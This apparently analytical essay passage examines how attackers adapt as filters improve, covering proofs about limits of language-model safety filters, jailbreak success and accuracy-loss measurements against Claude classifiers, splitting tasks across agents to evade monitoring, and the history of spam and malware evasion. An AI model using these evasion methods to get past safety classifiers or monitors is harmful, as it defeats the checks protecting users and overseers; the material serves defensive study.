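The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that honest prompts are highly varied, and that the filter cannot use the model's internal workings. It also uses a model built for the proof, and Ball and colleagues concede that this model's behaviour may be contrived. A companion result covers filters on the model's answers, even filters that run longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise, because the filter has no direct access to the standard that decides which answers are harmful.

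Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That follows if "safe" means a guarantee for every possible model, but the proof does not show how many attacks a filter would stop on the particular model a company runs.

Glukhov and colleagues reach similar conclusions with other arguments. One uses Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. No filter can therefore reliably recognise every harmful program. They note that the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, though judging what a program will do is also hard in practice.

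Another of their proofs assumes that a model can apply any reversible disguise the user specifies to its answer, that the user may know how to undo it, and that the filter must treat a disguised harmful answer like the plain one. Any output could then be a harmful answer in disguise, so a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing. A real company could instead block whatever its filter cannot read. Some honest users would be denied answers they need, but most people never need a disguised answer.

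Imperfect filters can still stop many attacks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks against the classifiers that protect some of Anthropic's models, and most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. Anthropic had already seen many of them through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, so the result is weaker evidence about new attacks.

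### What identity, history and context add

The TV bound applies to the features a filter uses, and a defender can add more. An extra feature can't lower TV, because the filter can ignore it. Wagner and Soto defeated a detector that recorded that a program had opened a file but not which file. They recommended that designers record such details, which would make it harder for an attacker to imitate normal behaviour.

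Account information can help a filter distinguish attackers from honest users even when they write the same text. If 40% of attackers but only 2% of honest users write from accounts less than a day old, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is at least 0.38, whatever they write. Attackers can respond by opening accounts in advance, which takes time and planning.

A longer history can help even more, as a dispute about detecting AI-written text shows. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing to limit how well any detector can perform. That limit falls towards chance as AI writing comes to resemble human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector can often examine many texts from the same author. If the texts are independent and even slightly distinctive, the TV between a collection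 of AI texts and a collection of human texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed rises with 1/TV², where TV is measured for single texts, so halving that TV roughly quadruples the number needed.

For example, suppose attackers send 60% of their requests at night and honest users send 40%. The TV is only 0.2 for one request, but it rises to about 0.69 for 25 independent requests from the same account and about 0.96 for 100. A company could flag accounts that sent at least 60 of their last 100 requests at night. Among a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, this would catch about 54 attackers and flag about 42 honest users. More than half of the flags would be correct, compared with one in 320 in the earlier example.

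When each request is almost ordinary, a defender needs a longer history to detect an attack. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, notes that the combined total variation distance (TV) of independent observations lies between the largest single TV and the sum of all of them. Ten independent requests with a TV of 0.01 each therefore have a combined TV of at most 0.1.

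The calculation also assumes that the company can tell which requests belong together and that the attacker doesn't change behaviour. But an attacker can use several accounts or start working in the daytime. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes attacks in which every other request is harmless and unrelated, and it describes how an attacker could spread the parts of a task across different tools and AI agents so that none of them has information about the whole task.

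### What imitation costs the attacker

Imitating ordinary use usually has drawbacks for attackers, who may have to work more slowly, ask for less at a time or accept a worse result. Without these drawbacks, every competent attacker would do it and filters would be nearly useless. In terms of the payoff p · v − c, imitation raises the chance of success p, but it also lowers the value v or raises the cost c.

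Communications engineers have proved that, in one setting, a sender who wants to stay hidden must send less. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) considers a sender who wants an observer to mistake a transmission for background noise. Over n uses of the channel, the amount of information the sender can pass on grows only with √n, so 100 times as many uses carry only ten times as much. Each use gives the observer a little more evidence, so the more uses the sender makes, the fainter each one has to be. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes an exception, in which a sender who hides information in the timing of a queue can keep up a steady rate if the sender and receiver share a long enough secret key.

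For jailbreaks, researchers have measured a related cost. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, asked whether a model still gives good answers after a jailbreak. Harmful answers are hard to grade, so they took biology and maths questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses when it does answer:

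tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

One method, in which a second AI model repeatedly rewrites the request, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths problems by up to 91%, from its normal 94% to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks obtained answers in more than 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26% across the methods tested. Other methods, including retraining the model, reduced accuracy little or not at all. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between the loss of accuracy and a jailbreak's success rate, the size of the model or the difficulty of the task.

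A tax of 26% can be enough to deter an attacker. In the previous section's example, method B brought in an average of 20 per attempt and cost 15. If the result were worth 26% less, B would lose 0.2 per attempt, and attackers would give up.

More recent measurements suggest defenders shouldn't count on this. Zhu and colleagues measured the tax for their 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, trying ten ways of asking each question and keeping the best score. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, the strongest, when it could think for as long as possible. At a 7.7% loss, method B would still earn about 3.5 per attempt.

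Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models clearly lose less performance when jailbroken, while Nikolić and colleagues had found no such pattern. Ciphers explain part of the difference. Nineteen of Zhu's 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding, and none of Nikolić's eight did. But methods without ciphers, such as role-play, also reduced performance less on the stronger Claude models. Nikolić and colleagues compared model sizes only within Llama 3.1, so their models may not have been capable enough for the loss to shrink.

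Averaging across attacks can also hide the one that matters most. Complex ciphers got past Anthropic's classifiers in 52% to 92% of attempts but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got through in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of accuracy when arguing that a model is safe to release.

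This evidence measures only indirectly what attackers lose by looking ordinary, because it includes attacks that look nothing like normal questions, such as ciphers and the machine-made text that Boundary Point Jailbreaking adds to a request. The tax is what attackers lose by getting past a defence by any route. Attackers who split a task into innocent questions may lose little, but they need the skill to plan the parts and put them together.

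The tax also seems higher for work that takes more reasoning. Across all the Claude models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 acted as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors may build up across steps, though they did not test this. If a jailbreak reduced the chance of getting each step right by 8%, a ten-step task would succeed only about 43% as often as without it.

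## What did spammers do as filters improved?

As filters improved, spammers had to keep changing their methods to get any spam through. Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, according to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox*. Only a small fraction of it reached users, most of whom found it an annoyance rather than a threat.

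### How a word-based filter scores a message

The earliest filters looked for fixed phrases, which spammers could simply stop using. Bayesian filters, which became popular in the early 2000s, weigh the words in a message by how often each has appeared in past spam and in past honest mail. Suppose a filter has these figures:

| Word | Share of spam that contains it | Share of honest mail that contains it | Ratio |
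|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| prize | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| meeting | 1% | 20% | 1/20 |

The filter starts from the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word it finds:

odds = P(spam) / P(honest) × P(word 1 | spam) / P(word 1 | honest) × P(word 2 | spam) / P(word 2 | honest) × …

If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. If the message contains "free" and "prize", the odds rise to 80 to 1, or a 99% chance. If it also contains "meeting", the odds drop to 4 to 1, or 80%, and a filter that blocks only messages above 95% lets it through. Programmers call this method naive Bayes because it treats every word as independent evidence, although some words tend to appear together.

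The threshold has to be high because users mind losing a legitimate message far more than seeing an unwanted one. Fawcett cites the technology chief of a filtering company, who argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering because users then have to search their spam folders for it.

Spammers can lower a message's spam score by disguising words the filter associates with spam or by adding words it associates with legitimate mail. They can also leave out readable words altogether, so that the filter has no word probabilities to multiply.

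### Disguised words and hidden markup

Spammers first disguised the words that filters looked for. By 2003, Fawcett was seeing spam with stray punctuation inside these words, or with the words split by hidden markup, which is formatting code that email programs read but don't display. People could still read the message, but simple filters no longer found the words. Filter designers then removed the added punctuation and markup before scoring messages, and some counted it as further evidence of spam.

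Disguises seem to have lasted longer when they could take many forms. At Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service, 5% of spam in 2003 encoded ordinary letters in an unusual way. Honest senders hardly ever did this, so it was easy to detect, and by 2004 the share was 0%. There were many more ways to split words with markup, some of them hard to detect, and the share of spam that did so rose from 7% to 15%. Goodman and colleagues concluded that spammers watched which tricks got through and dropped the ones that didn't. These shares alone can't show that the same spammers used both tricks, but they fit Majumdar and Chavan's result that a repair helps most when it covers a whole family of attacks.

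### Padding with innocent words

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), estimated how many words spammers would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past a filter. They tested two filters, both trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

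| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Backfires | Backfires |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| By sending a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| By sending more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words backfired because spammers had already used them so often that they had become a sign of spam. Sending test messages helped most, but it took time and effort. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests would be reasonable for someone trying to reach ten million inboxes, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

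With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But a spammer who could test messages against it needed to add only about a third as many words to get past it as to get past naive Bayes. A comparison on past spam would therefore have favoured the filter that was easier for an adaptive spammer to beat.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, padding reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After being retrained on some of the padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. The simulated spammers kept using the same word list, however, so the experiment did not test whether retraining could keep up with spammers who keep finding new words.

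The example above shows how retraining helps a filter catch padded spam but can also make it block honest mail. Suppose spammers add "meeting" to their messages until it appears in 10% of spam. After retraining, the word's ratio rises from 1/20 to 1/2, and the padded message has odds of 40 to 1, so the filter blocks it again. But the filter now also blocks a club secretary's invitation to a meeting with a free prize draw, which it would have let through before. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a test in which padded spam likewise made a filter more likely to flag honest mail.

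### Pictures, short messages and borrowed computers

By 2006 many spammers were hiding incriminating words from filters by putting the sales pitch in a picture and surrounding it with harmless text. Software that reads text in images was too slow to run on mail servers at the time. Many email providers blocked pictures stored on the web, so spammers attached the pictures to the messages instead. Providers then looked for identical pictures, so spammers made each copy slightly different.

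Zeller (2006), in *The Fight Against V1@gra (and Other Spam)*, reported that picture messages were so much larger than text that spammers used more bandwidth to send fewer of them. Zdrnja (2006), in *More spam for your inbox*, described other spammers who sent messages of only a couple of words, which left a Bayesian filter little to score. They put the advertisement in an attached file, which the recipient had to open.

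Defenders also began using shared lists of internet addresses to block the computers that sent spam. Most lists were updated only about once an hour, so some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address before moving to the next. Others rented botnets, networks of computers that specialists had infected without the owners' knowledge. Goodman and colleagues mention one operator who charged $3 per computer per month.

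SenderID, released in 2004, let a mail server check that a message came from the domain it named. Spammers initially used it more than honest senders did. They registered their own domains and truthfully confirmed that their messages came from those domains, so proof of identity did not at first separate them from honest senders. SenderID was still useful against impersonation, and it let filters build a record of which domains sent honest mail.

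### Which tricks died out

Pu and Webb (2006) measured how long spammers' tricks lasted. They ran a large archive of spam through SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of tests for particular message features, and tracked how often each test matched each month. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis in *Spam Construction Trends* with spam they had collected between 2003 and 2007.

| What happened to the feature | Pu and Webb (495 tests) | Irwin and Friedman |
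|---|---|---|
| Died out or nearly so | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

In each study, about half of the features died out, but differences between the studies make this agreement less meaningful. Irwin and Friedman had less than a tenth as many messages per month as Pu and Webb, used a different version of the filter, and had to write their own definitions because Pu and Webb had not published theirs. Under those definitions, a feature that hardly ever appeared could count as having died out.

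A trick can also seem to die out when spammers change it just enough for the test to miss it. Irwin and Friedman suggest this as one explanation for their results. The studies are therefore good evidence that spammers kept changing their messages, but weak evidence that they were running out of tricks.

Goodman and colleagues were unsure whether spammers were making progress. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on spam even a few weeks old, and some new techniques at Hotmail stopped working within a week. Yet when they tested old and new filters on old and new mail, they found no material difference linked to the age of the mail. Spammers may simply have been rotating through tricks, each of which worked again once filters had stopped checking for it.

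Spammers still use padding. In July 2026 the email-security company Barracuda reported more than a million phishing messages since April that contained hidden harmless text, such as stories and project notes. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) explains that this text can also mislead filters based on AI models, which may read words that the recipient never sees. But the hiding itself is a new clue for filters, as Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious mail than in honest mail. It is not proof of spam, because honest marketers also hide parts of a message, for example to show different layouts on phones and computers.

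### From bulk mail to business email compromise

Kaspersky, another security company, observed in its review of 2006 that spammers were disguising advertisements as personal letters. Business email compromise (BEC) goes much further. The attacker poses as a colleague, supplier or lawyer, sometimes using that person's hacked account, and asks for a payment to a new bank account. The message may have no link, attachment or sales pitch, and its wording may match that of a genuine request. If it does, the total variation distance between fraudulent and genuine requests is close to zero for a filter that uses only the text.

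The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the number of complaints and the losses that victims reported.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEC complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| BEC losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Phishing and spoofing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |

In 2025, business email compromise (BEC) accounted for 2.5% of all complaints but 15% of losses. BEC losses averaged about $123,000 per complaint, compared with about $1,100 for phishing and spoofing, the FBI's category for messages that trick people into giving away personal or financial details.

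Bulk spam is far more common than business email compromise (BEC). Barracuda examined 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and classed one in three as malicious or unwanted, according to SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally* (2026). That is about a billion messages in one month from one company's data, compared with fewer than 25,000 BEC complaints in a year. Complaints understate the number of BEC attempts because they come only from victims who report them. Even so, a filter could block 99.9% of unwanted messages and still stop almost no BEC, which is one of the most expensive kinds of email fraud.

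There is little evidence that filters turned spammers into BEC fraudsters, and the two trades need different skills. A bulk spammer needs cheap computers and something to sell, while a BEC fraudster has to learn who pays whom in a particular company and find bank accounts to receive the money. The FBI's figures don't show an obvious shift either. Phishing and spoofing complaints fell by about 105,000 in 2024, while BEC complaints stayed almost level. However, one BEC fraud brings in as much as a hundred phishing cases, so a few offenders could have switched without much effect on the count. It seems more likely that a separate trade grew up alongside bulk spam, as card counterfeiting did in Canada.

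More recent figures point to growth but not to its cause. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*, from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition, reports that BEC attacks seeking wire transfers rose by 136% from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports a further rise of 88% in that quarter, with attackers seeking an average of $61,732 per attempt. Complaints to the FBI rose by only 16% over the whole of 2025. APWG counts the attempts its members see, which can jump when one group runs a large campaign, so its quarterly changes are a poor guide to the long-term trend.

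### Spam and phishing written by AI

AI models make it easy to write fluent messages and to vary each one. Researchers from Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago estimated that AI generated 51% of spam in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. For business email compromise (BEC) messages, the share was about 14%.

Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email. The researchers therefore checked how often three detectors were wrong, using emails sent before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when almost no email was machine-written, and emails they had generated with AI models. All three detectors showed a steady increase in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release, and the figures of 51% and 14% are conservative estimates from the most precise one. Barracuda had identified all the emails studied as malicious,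 so the result describes the mix of detected attacks. If AI helps messages get past filters, its share of successful attacks could be higher.

Other estimates are hard to reconcile with these. The security-training company Hoxhunt put AI-written phishing at 1% to 4% of detected attacks until late 2025, then at 56% of the attacks that got past filters in December, according to SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*. The apparent fourteenfold rise may partly reflect this change in what Hoxhunt counted. The software company Kaseya cited 83% for 2025, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026). Without knowing how each company identified AI writing, we can safely conclude only that its use has become common.

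Wei Hao, a computer scientist who worked on the Barracuda study, said attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and to remove errors. They also used it to produce several versions of the same message. Spammers were already randomising their messages by 2007 to defeat filters that look for copies of known spam, but AI makes this easier.

AI may matter more for targeted fraud, where skilled labour used to be the main expense. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing emails in an experiment with human recipients. Of those who received a generic message, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for messages written by human experts and 54% for messages from a fully automated AI system. AI could therefore let people without the experts' skills do as well as the experts. It lowers the cost c of the targeted method in the attacker's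 payoff, so fewer attackers give up when bulk mail stops working.

AI can also help defenders. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recognised 97.25% of phishing emails in the larger of two datasets without flagging any legitimate ones. The models did better when Heiding and colleagues asked them whether a message was suspicious than when asked about its purpose. A mail provider would still need to know whether false alarms stay as rare across millions of legitimate messages.

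Only 135 of the 24,768 business email compromise complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million. The true figures are probably higher, because a victim usually can't tell how a fraudster wrote a convincing email.

### Where defenders have done better

Filters have kept email usable for decades, and spam may also have become a smaller share of it. Barracuda's figure of one in three emails is far below the 80% of 2007. But the two figures come from different sets of mailboxes, and spam's share would also fall if legitimate mail grew faster than spam, so they don't show how much less spam people send.

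Defenders can also target services that many attackers share. In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that supplied criminals with phishing tools. Messages linked to it fell to 1.2 million in June, 92% below their monthly average in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026). Part of that fall came before the disruption. Microsoft's monthly percentages imply about 8.7 million messages in February, so the fall from February to June was about 86%. But traffic from one service doesn't show how many of its customers gave up and how many moved to a rival.

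Payments were a better target for defenders, because spammers who sell goods have to collect money. Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed links in spam for medicines, replica goods and software, and placed orders to see which banks processed the payments. A handful of banks processed payments for about 95% of the goods advertised. A spammer can replace a blocked web address quickly and cheaply, but a seller who loses a bank has to persuade another to take their business. McCoy and colleagues (2012) tracked these banking relationships for two years and found that sustained complaints from brand owners, backed by the card networks, could seriously disrupt the sellers.

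Closing a seller's bank account lowers the value v of every message that advertises the seller's goods, whether its text is disguised, padded or inside a picture, so switching between these methods doesn't help the spammer. Closing sellers' accounts does nothing against business email compromise (BEC), where the victim sends money directly to an account the fraudster controls.

For BEC and similar frauds, the FBI asks banks to freeze the money before criminals can move it on. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. One freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the FBI had an account frozen after a home buyer in Missouri sent it more than $1.3 million. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the fraud and alerted the sending bank, which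 recalled the money.

The amount frozen was still only about 3% of the losses victims reported that year. Criminals who take over a victim's bank account can make freezing harder by sending the money to 50 or more accounts at several banks at once. The FBI saw more of these cases in 2025, though it did not attribute the increase to its success in freezing single transfers.

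## What did intruders do as malware became easier to block?

Unlike a spammer, who only has to reach an inbox, an intruder has to gain control of a computer or an account. Many intruders do this with malware, which is software written to cause harm. As security products got better at blocking malware, some intruders changed how they delivered it and others found ways to break in without it.

### The macro block as a natural experiment

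Office workers use macros to automate repetitive tasks. Attackers emailed documents containing macros, such as fake invoices, and persuaded recipients to click a button that let the macros run. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would turn off an older kind of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would block the main kind in files from the internet. It withdrew the second change in July 2022 after customers complained, then restored it later that month (The Record, *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*, 2022).

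Office recognises a file from the internet by the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows attaches to it. But if a document arrived inside a container, such as a compressed archive or a disk image, the tag was often on the container and not on the document. Attackers could also avoid macros by sending a Windows shortcut, a small file that starts another program.

Proofpoint counted email campaigns of each kind, using attacks that its analysts had examined by hand.

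| Attachment | Change in number of campaigns, October 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | down about 66% |
| Containers and shortcuts together | up nearly 175% |
| Shortcuts alone | up 1,675% |

The rise in shortcuts sounds enormous, but an increase from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce it.

The best evidence that attackers switched comes from groups that Proofpoint was already following. Of 15 groups that used disk images, more than half began using them after January 2022, and at least ten groups adopted shortcut files from February. The group behind the Emotet malware sent unusually large numbers of macro documents in March, was less active in April, then began using shortcut files and Excel add-ins as well.

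The macro block has some weaknesses as an experiment. It had no comparison group, and Microsoft made two changes several months apart. Microsoft was still introducing the second change during the period Proofpoint studied, so some attackers probably changed methods in anticipation. Some may also have kept using macros by putting the same documents inside container files.

Even specialists found it hard to predict what attackers would switch to. Proofpoint initially expected Excel add-ins to become a leading replacement, but attackers still used them much less than containers, shortcuts or macros.

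The percentages alone do not show whether the total number of campaigns rose or fell between October 2021 and June, because that also depends on how many macro, container and shortcut campaigns there were at the start.

| Container and shortcut campaigns in October | Total in October | Total in June | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 89 | −26% |
| 38 | 138 | 138 | none |
| 60 | 160 | 199 | +24% |

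The total number of campaigns fell if macro campaigns outnumbered the others by more than about 2.7 to 1 in October. A count of campaigns also leaves out how many people received the messages and how many computers the attackers infected.

Sophos, another security company, saw a similar but less clear pattern in its detections from April to September 2022. Wixey reported in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* that detections of common Office formats declined while those of disk images rose to a peak in July. Detections of common archives such as ZIP and RAR hardly changed, apart from a spike in September. Wixey thought it was hard to say whether archives were replacing macros.

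The new methods were often more complicated. In several cases that Sophos handled in August 2022, the attack had six stages, including the first email and the final malware. If each stage worked 90% of the time, the whole attack would work only about 53% of the time. Some makers of archive software also began passing the tag on to the files inside, which closed part of the gap.

Email has since become a less common way in, at least among the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that email phishing accounted for 22% of intrusions in 2022, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, counting only cases where investigators could tell how the intruder got in. Kutscher (2026), summarising those findings in *M-Trends 2026*, credits better automated controls for the decline and says that attackers turned to the telephone instead. Voice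 phishing, in which a caller talks the victim into giving access, accounted for 11% of intrusions in 2025.

Part of the latest fall may come from Mandiant now separating email phishing from voice phishing more carefully. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which combines cases from almost a hundred organisations, found that phishing stayed at 16% of breaches. These figures cover every kind of phishing, so they don't show how the use of macros changed.

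### How intruders work without malware

An intruder with a stolen password can log in like an employee. Criminals called initial access brokers sell such access, and Verizon found that they typically charged about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. The median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875, so a buyer of ordinary accounts recovers the purchase price if about one in 200 leads to a ransom of that size. The buyer has other costs, but the price of access is unlikely to deter many attackers.

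Attackers who buy access also don't have to learn how to break in. In 30% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 that involved ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), another group had broken in first. That was twice the share in 2024.

Once inside, intruders can use the same programs as administrators, a tactic security specialists call living off the land. In ransomware cases, Mandiant saw publicly available and commercial tools much more often than malware. Two of the most common were a file-compression program and a Windows utility that lists the servers controlling a network. But Mandiant's category also includes Mimikatz, which steals passwords, so not all the tools in it would look legitimate.

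Companies use remote monitoring and management (RMM) software to look after their computers from a distance, and it gives an intruder the same control. Verizon found that the use of RMM software rose by 240% in a year in system intrusions, its term for complex break-ins that mostly involve ransomware. In the same kind of break-in, the use of backdoors and similar malware for remote control fell by 27%. These changes are consistent with intruders replacing malware with legitimate software. Across all breaches, though, the share with a backdoor or similar malware rose slightly, from 14% to 16%.

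Intruders can also trick users into giving them access. In one scheme that Verizon describes, attackers sign an employee up for a flood of unwanted email, then pose as the company's help desk and offer to fix the problem. The employee lets them control the computer, often through software the company already allows. A scanner that examines only files finds nothing wrong, because every program involved is legitimate. To catch this attack, a company needs other information, such as whether the help desk really contacted the employee.

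North Korean IT workers go further by getting hired under false or stolen identities and then using the accounts their employer gives them. In the cases Mandiant investigated, employers took a median of 122 days to discover them, compared with 14 days for intrusions in general.

### Why the malware-free share can mislead

CrowdStrike, whose software watches for attacks on its customers' computers, reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 were malware-free, up from 51% in 2020 (*2026 Global Threat Report*). This doesn't necessarily mean that attacks without malware became much more common, because the share would also rise if detections involving malware fell. For example, if CrowdStrike made 100 detections in 2020, 51 of them were malware-free. The share would reach 82% if that number stayed the same while detections involving malware fell from 49 to 11.

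| | Malware-free | With malware | Total | Malware-free share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51 | 49 | 100 | 51% |
| 2025, if only detections with malware changed | 51 | 11 | 62 | 82% |
| 2025, if only malware-free detections changed | 223 | 49 | 272 | 82% |

The second row shows attrition, since malware has become much rarer and nothing has replaced it. In the third row, attacks without malware have more than quadrupled.

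Changes in what CrowdStrike detects could also raise the share. CrowdStrike may have become better at noticing suspicious behaviour by legitimate programs, or its customers may have connected more of their cloud accounts to its monitoring. Other products, such as mail filters, may also stop more malware before it reaches a computer that CrowdStrike monitors. The rise is large enough that some change in attackers' methods seems likely, especially since Verizon and Mandiant describe similar behaviour. But the percentage does not measure how much of the rise came from attackers switching methods.

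The same caution applies to fake CAPTCHAs, web pages that imitate the tests used to tell people from bots. In a common version called ClickFix, the page tells visitors to copy a command and run it on their own computer. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that incidents with such lures rose by 563% in 2025, which could be a rise from 30 incidents to about 200 or from 3,000 to about 20,000.

Verizon reports that ClickFix made up about 2.7% of the attacks that security software blocked in the browser, far behind ordinary phishing pages and malicious downloads. Its share of successful attacks could be higher, because the method relies on the user to do something that software might otherwise have stopped.

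### What Verizon and Mandiant found

Verizon found malware in 63% of breaches, while CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections were malware-free. Both can be true because a single breach can produce many detections. If an intruder sets off nine alerts by misusing legitimate tools and a tenth by launching ransomware, 90% of the detections are malware-free, but the breach still involved malware.

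For its 2026 report, Verizon gathered more data in bulk from ransomware groups and public extortion campaigns, which would tend to raise its percentage of breaches with malware. Ransomware alone appeared in 48% of breaches. The safest conclusion is that many intruders now use less malware during a break-in, but a large share of break-ins still end with it.

The clearest decline is in the use of Cobalt Strike, a commercial kit for testing a company's defences that criminals also use to control the computers they break into. Its main component, Beacon, appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Verizon also saw less use of Cobalt Strike and attributed this to defenders becoming better at detecting it.

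Some intruders may have moved from Cobalt Strike to other malware. Mandiant found 224 malware families (groups of programs that share much of their code) in its 2025 investigations, up from 205 the year before. No family appeared in more than about 3% of investigations. A defender who blocks one popular family may then face many rarer ones, which are harder to recognise because there are fewer examples of each to learn from.

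The share of intrusions that began with stolen passwords fell, even though malware had become easier to block. Mandiant put it at 16% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. Verizon reports a fall from 22% to 13%, though the second figure would have been 16% under the previous year's categories. These percentages cover only how intruders first got in. Intruders misused passwords at some point in 39% of the breaches Verizon examined, more than any other method it tracked in this way.

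Exploiting software flaws grew more than any other way of getting in, rising from 20% to 31% of breaches in Verizon's data. Mandiant puts it at 32% and has ranked it first for six years running. Exploiting a flaw usually means sending a program something that honest users would never send, so not all attackers have moved towards ordinary-looking behaviour.

This growth may also have a cause unrelated to blocked malware, which is that attackers had more software flaws available to use. In 2025, the typical organisation had 16 flaws to repair from the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit, up from 11 in 2024. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days.

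### Did losses fall?

Ransom payments fell by about 8% in 2025, to roughly $820 million, while the number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by about 50%, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis reported in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* (2026). Payments can be tracked because criminals usually collect them in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record. They are a partial test of how intruders fared, since one would expect payments to hold up if intruders could change methods without losing income.

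Even that small fall in payments is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports that the 2025 total may reach or exceed $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments. An 8% fall to $820 million implies a 2024 total of about $890 million, so a revision to $900 million would erase the decline unless the 2024 figure also rose.

The rise in attacks is even less certain. Verizon compared the victims that ransomware groups publicly listed with the payments it could trace. For the median group, only about 9% of listed victims had paid. The share may be low because groups relist old victims or invent new ones to seem more successful, and because victims who pay quickly may never be listed.

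Verizon and Chainalysis both report that a smaller share of victims paid in 2025, but they agree on little else. The Chainalysis figures in this table come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the 2024 median is calculated from the 368% increase reported there.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of victims who paid, Chainalysis | 63.8% | 28.8% |
| Share of victims who paid, Verizon | 35% | 31% |
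| Median payment, Chainalysis | about $13,000 | nearly $60,000 |
| Median payment, Verizon | $150,000 | $139,875 |

A victim that can restore its files from a backup has less reason to pay, so good backups lower the value v of an attack however the intruder got in. Ransomware groups seem to have responded to this too. Mandiant reports that they now systematically attack backups and the systems a company needs for recovery. This displacement of target can make an attack more damaging even if the victim refuses to pay.

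Ransoms are also only part of the harm. An attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 disrupted online sales and stock control for weeks, and Verizon cites an estimated loss of £300 million. That is nearly half the value of all the ransom payments Chainalysis counted worldwide that year.

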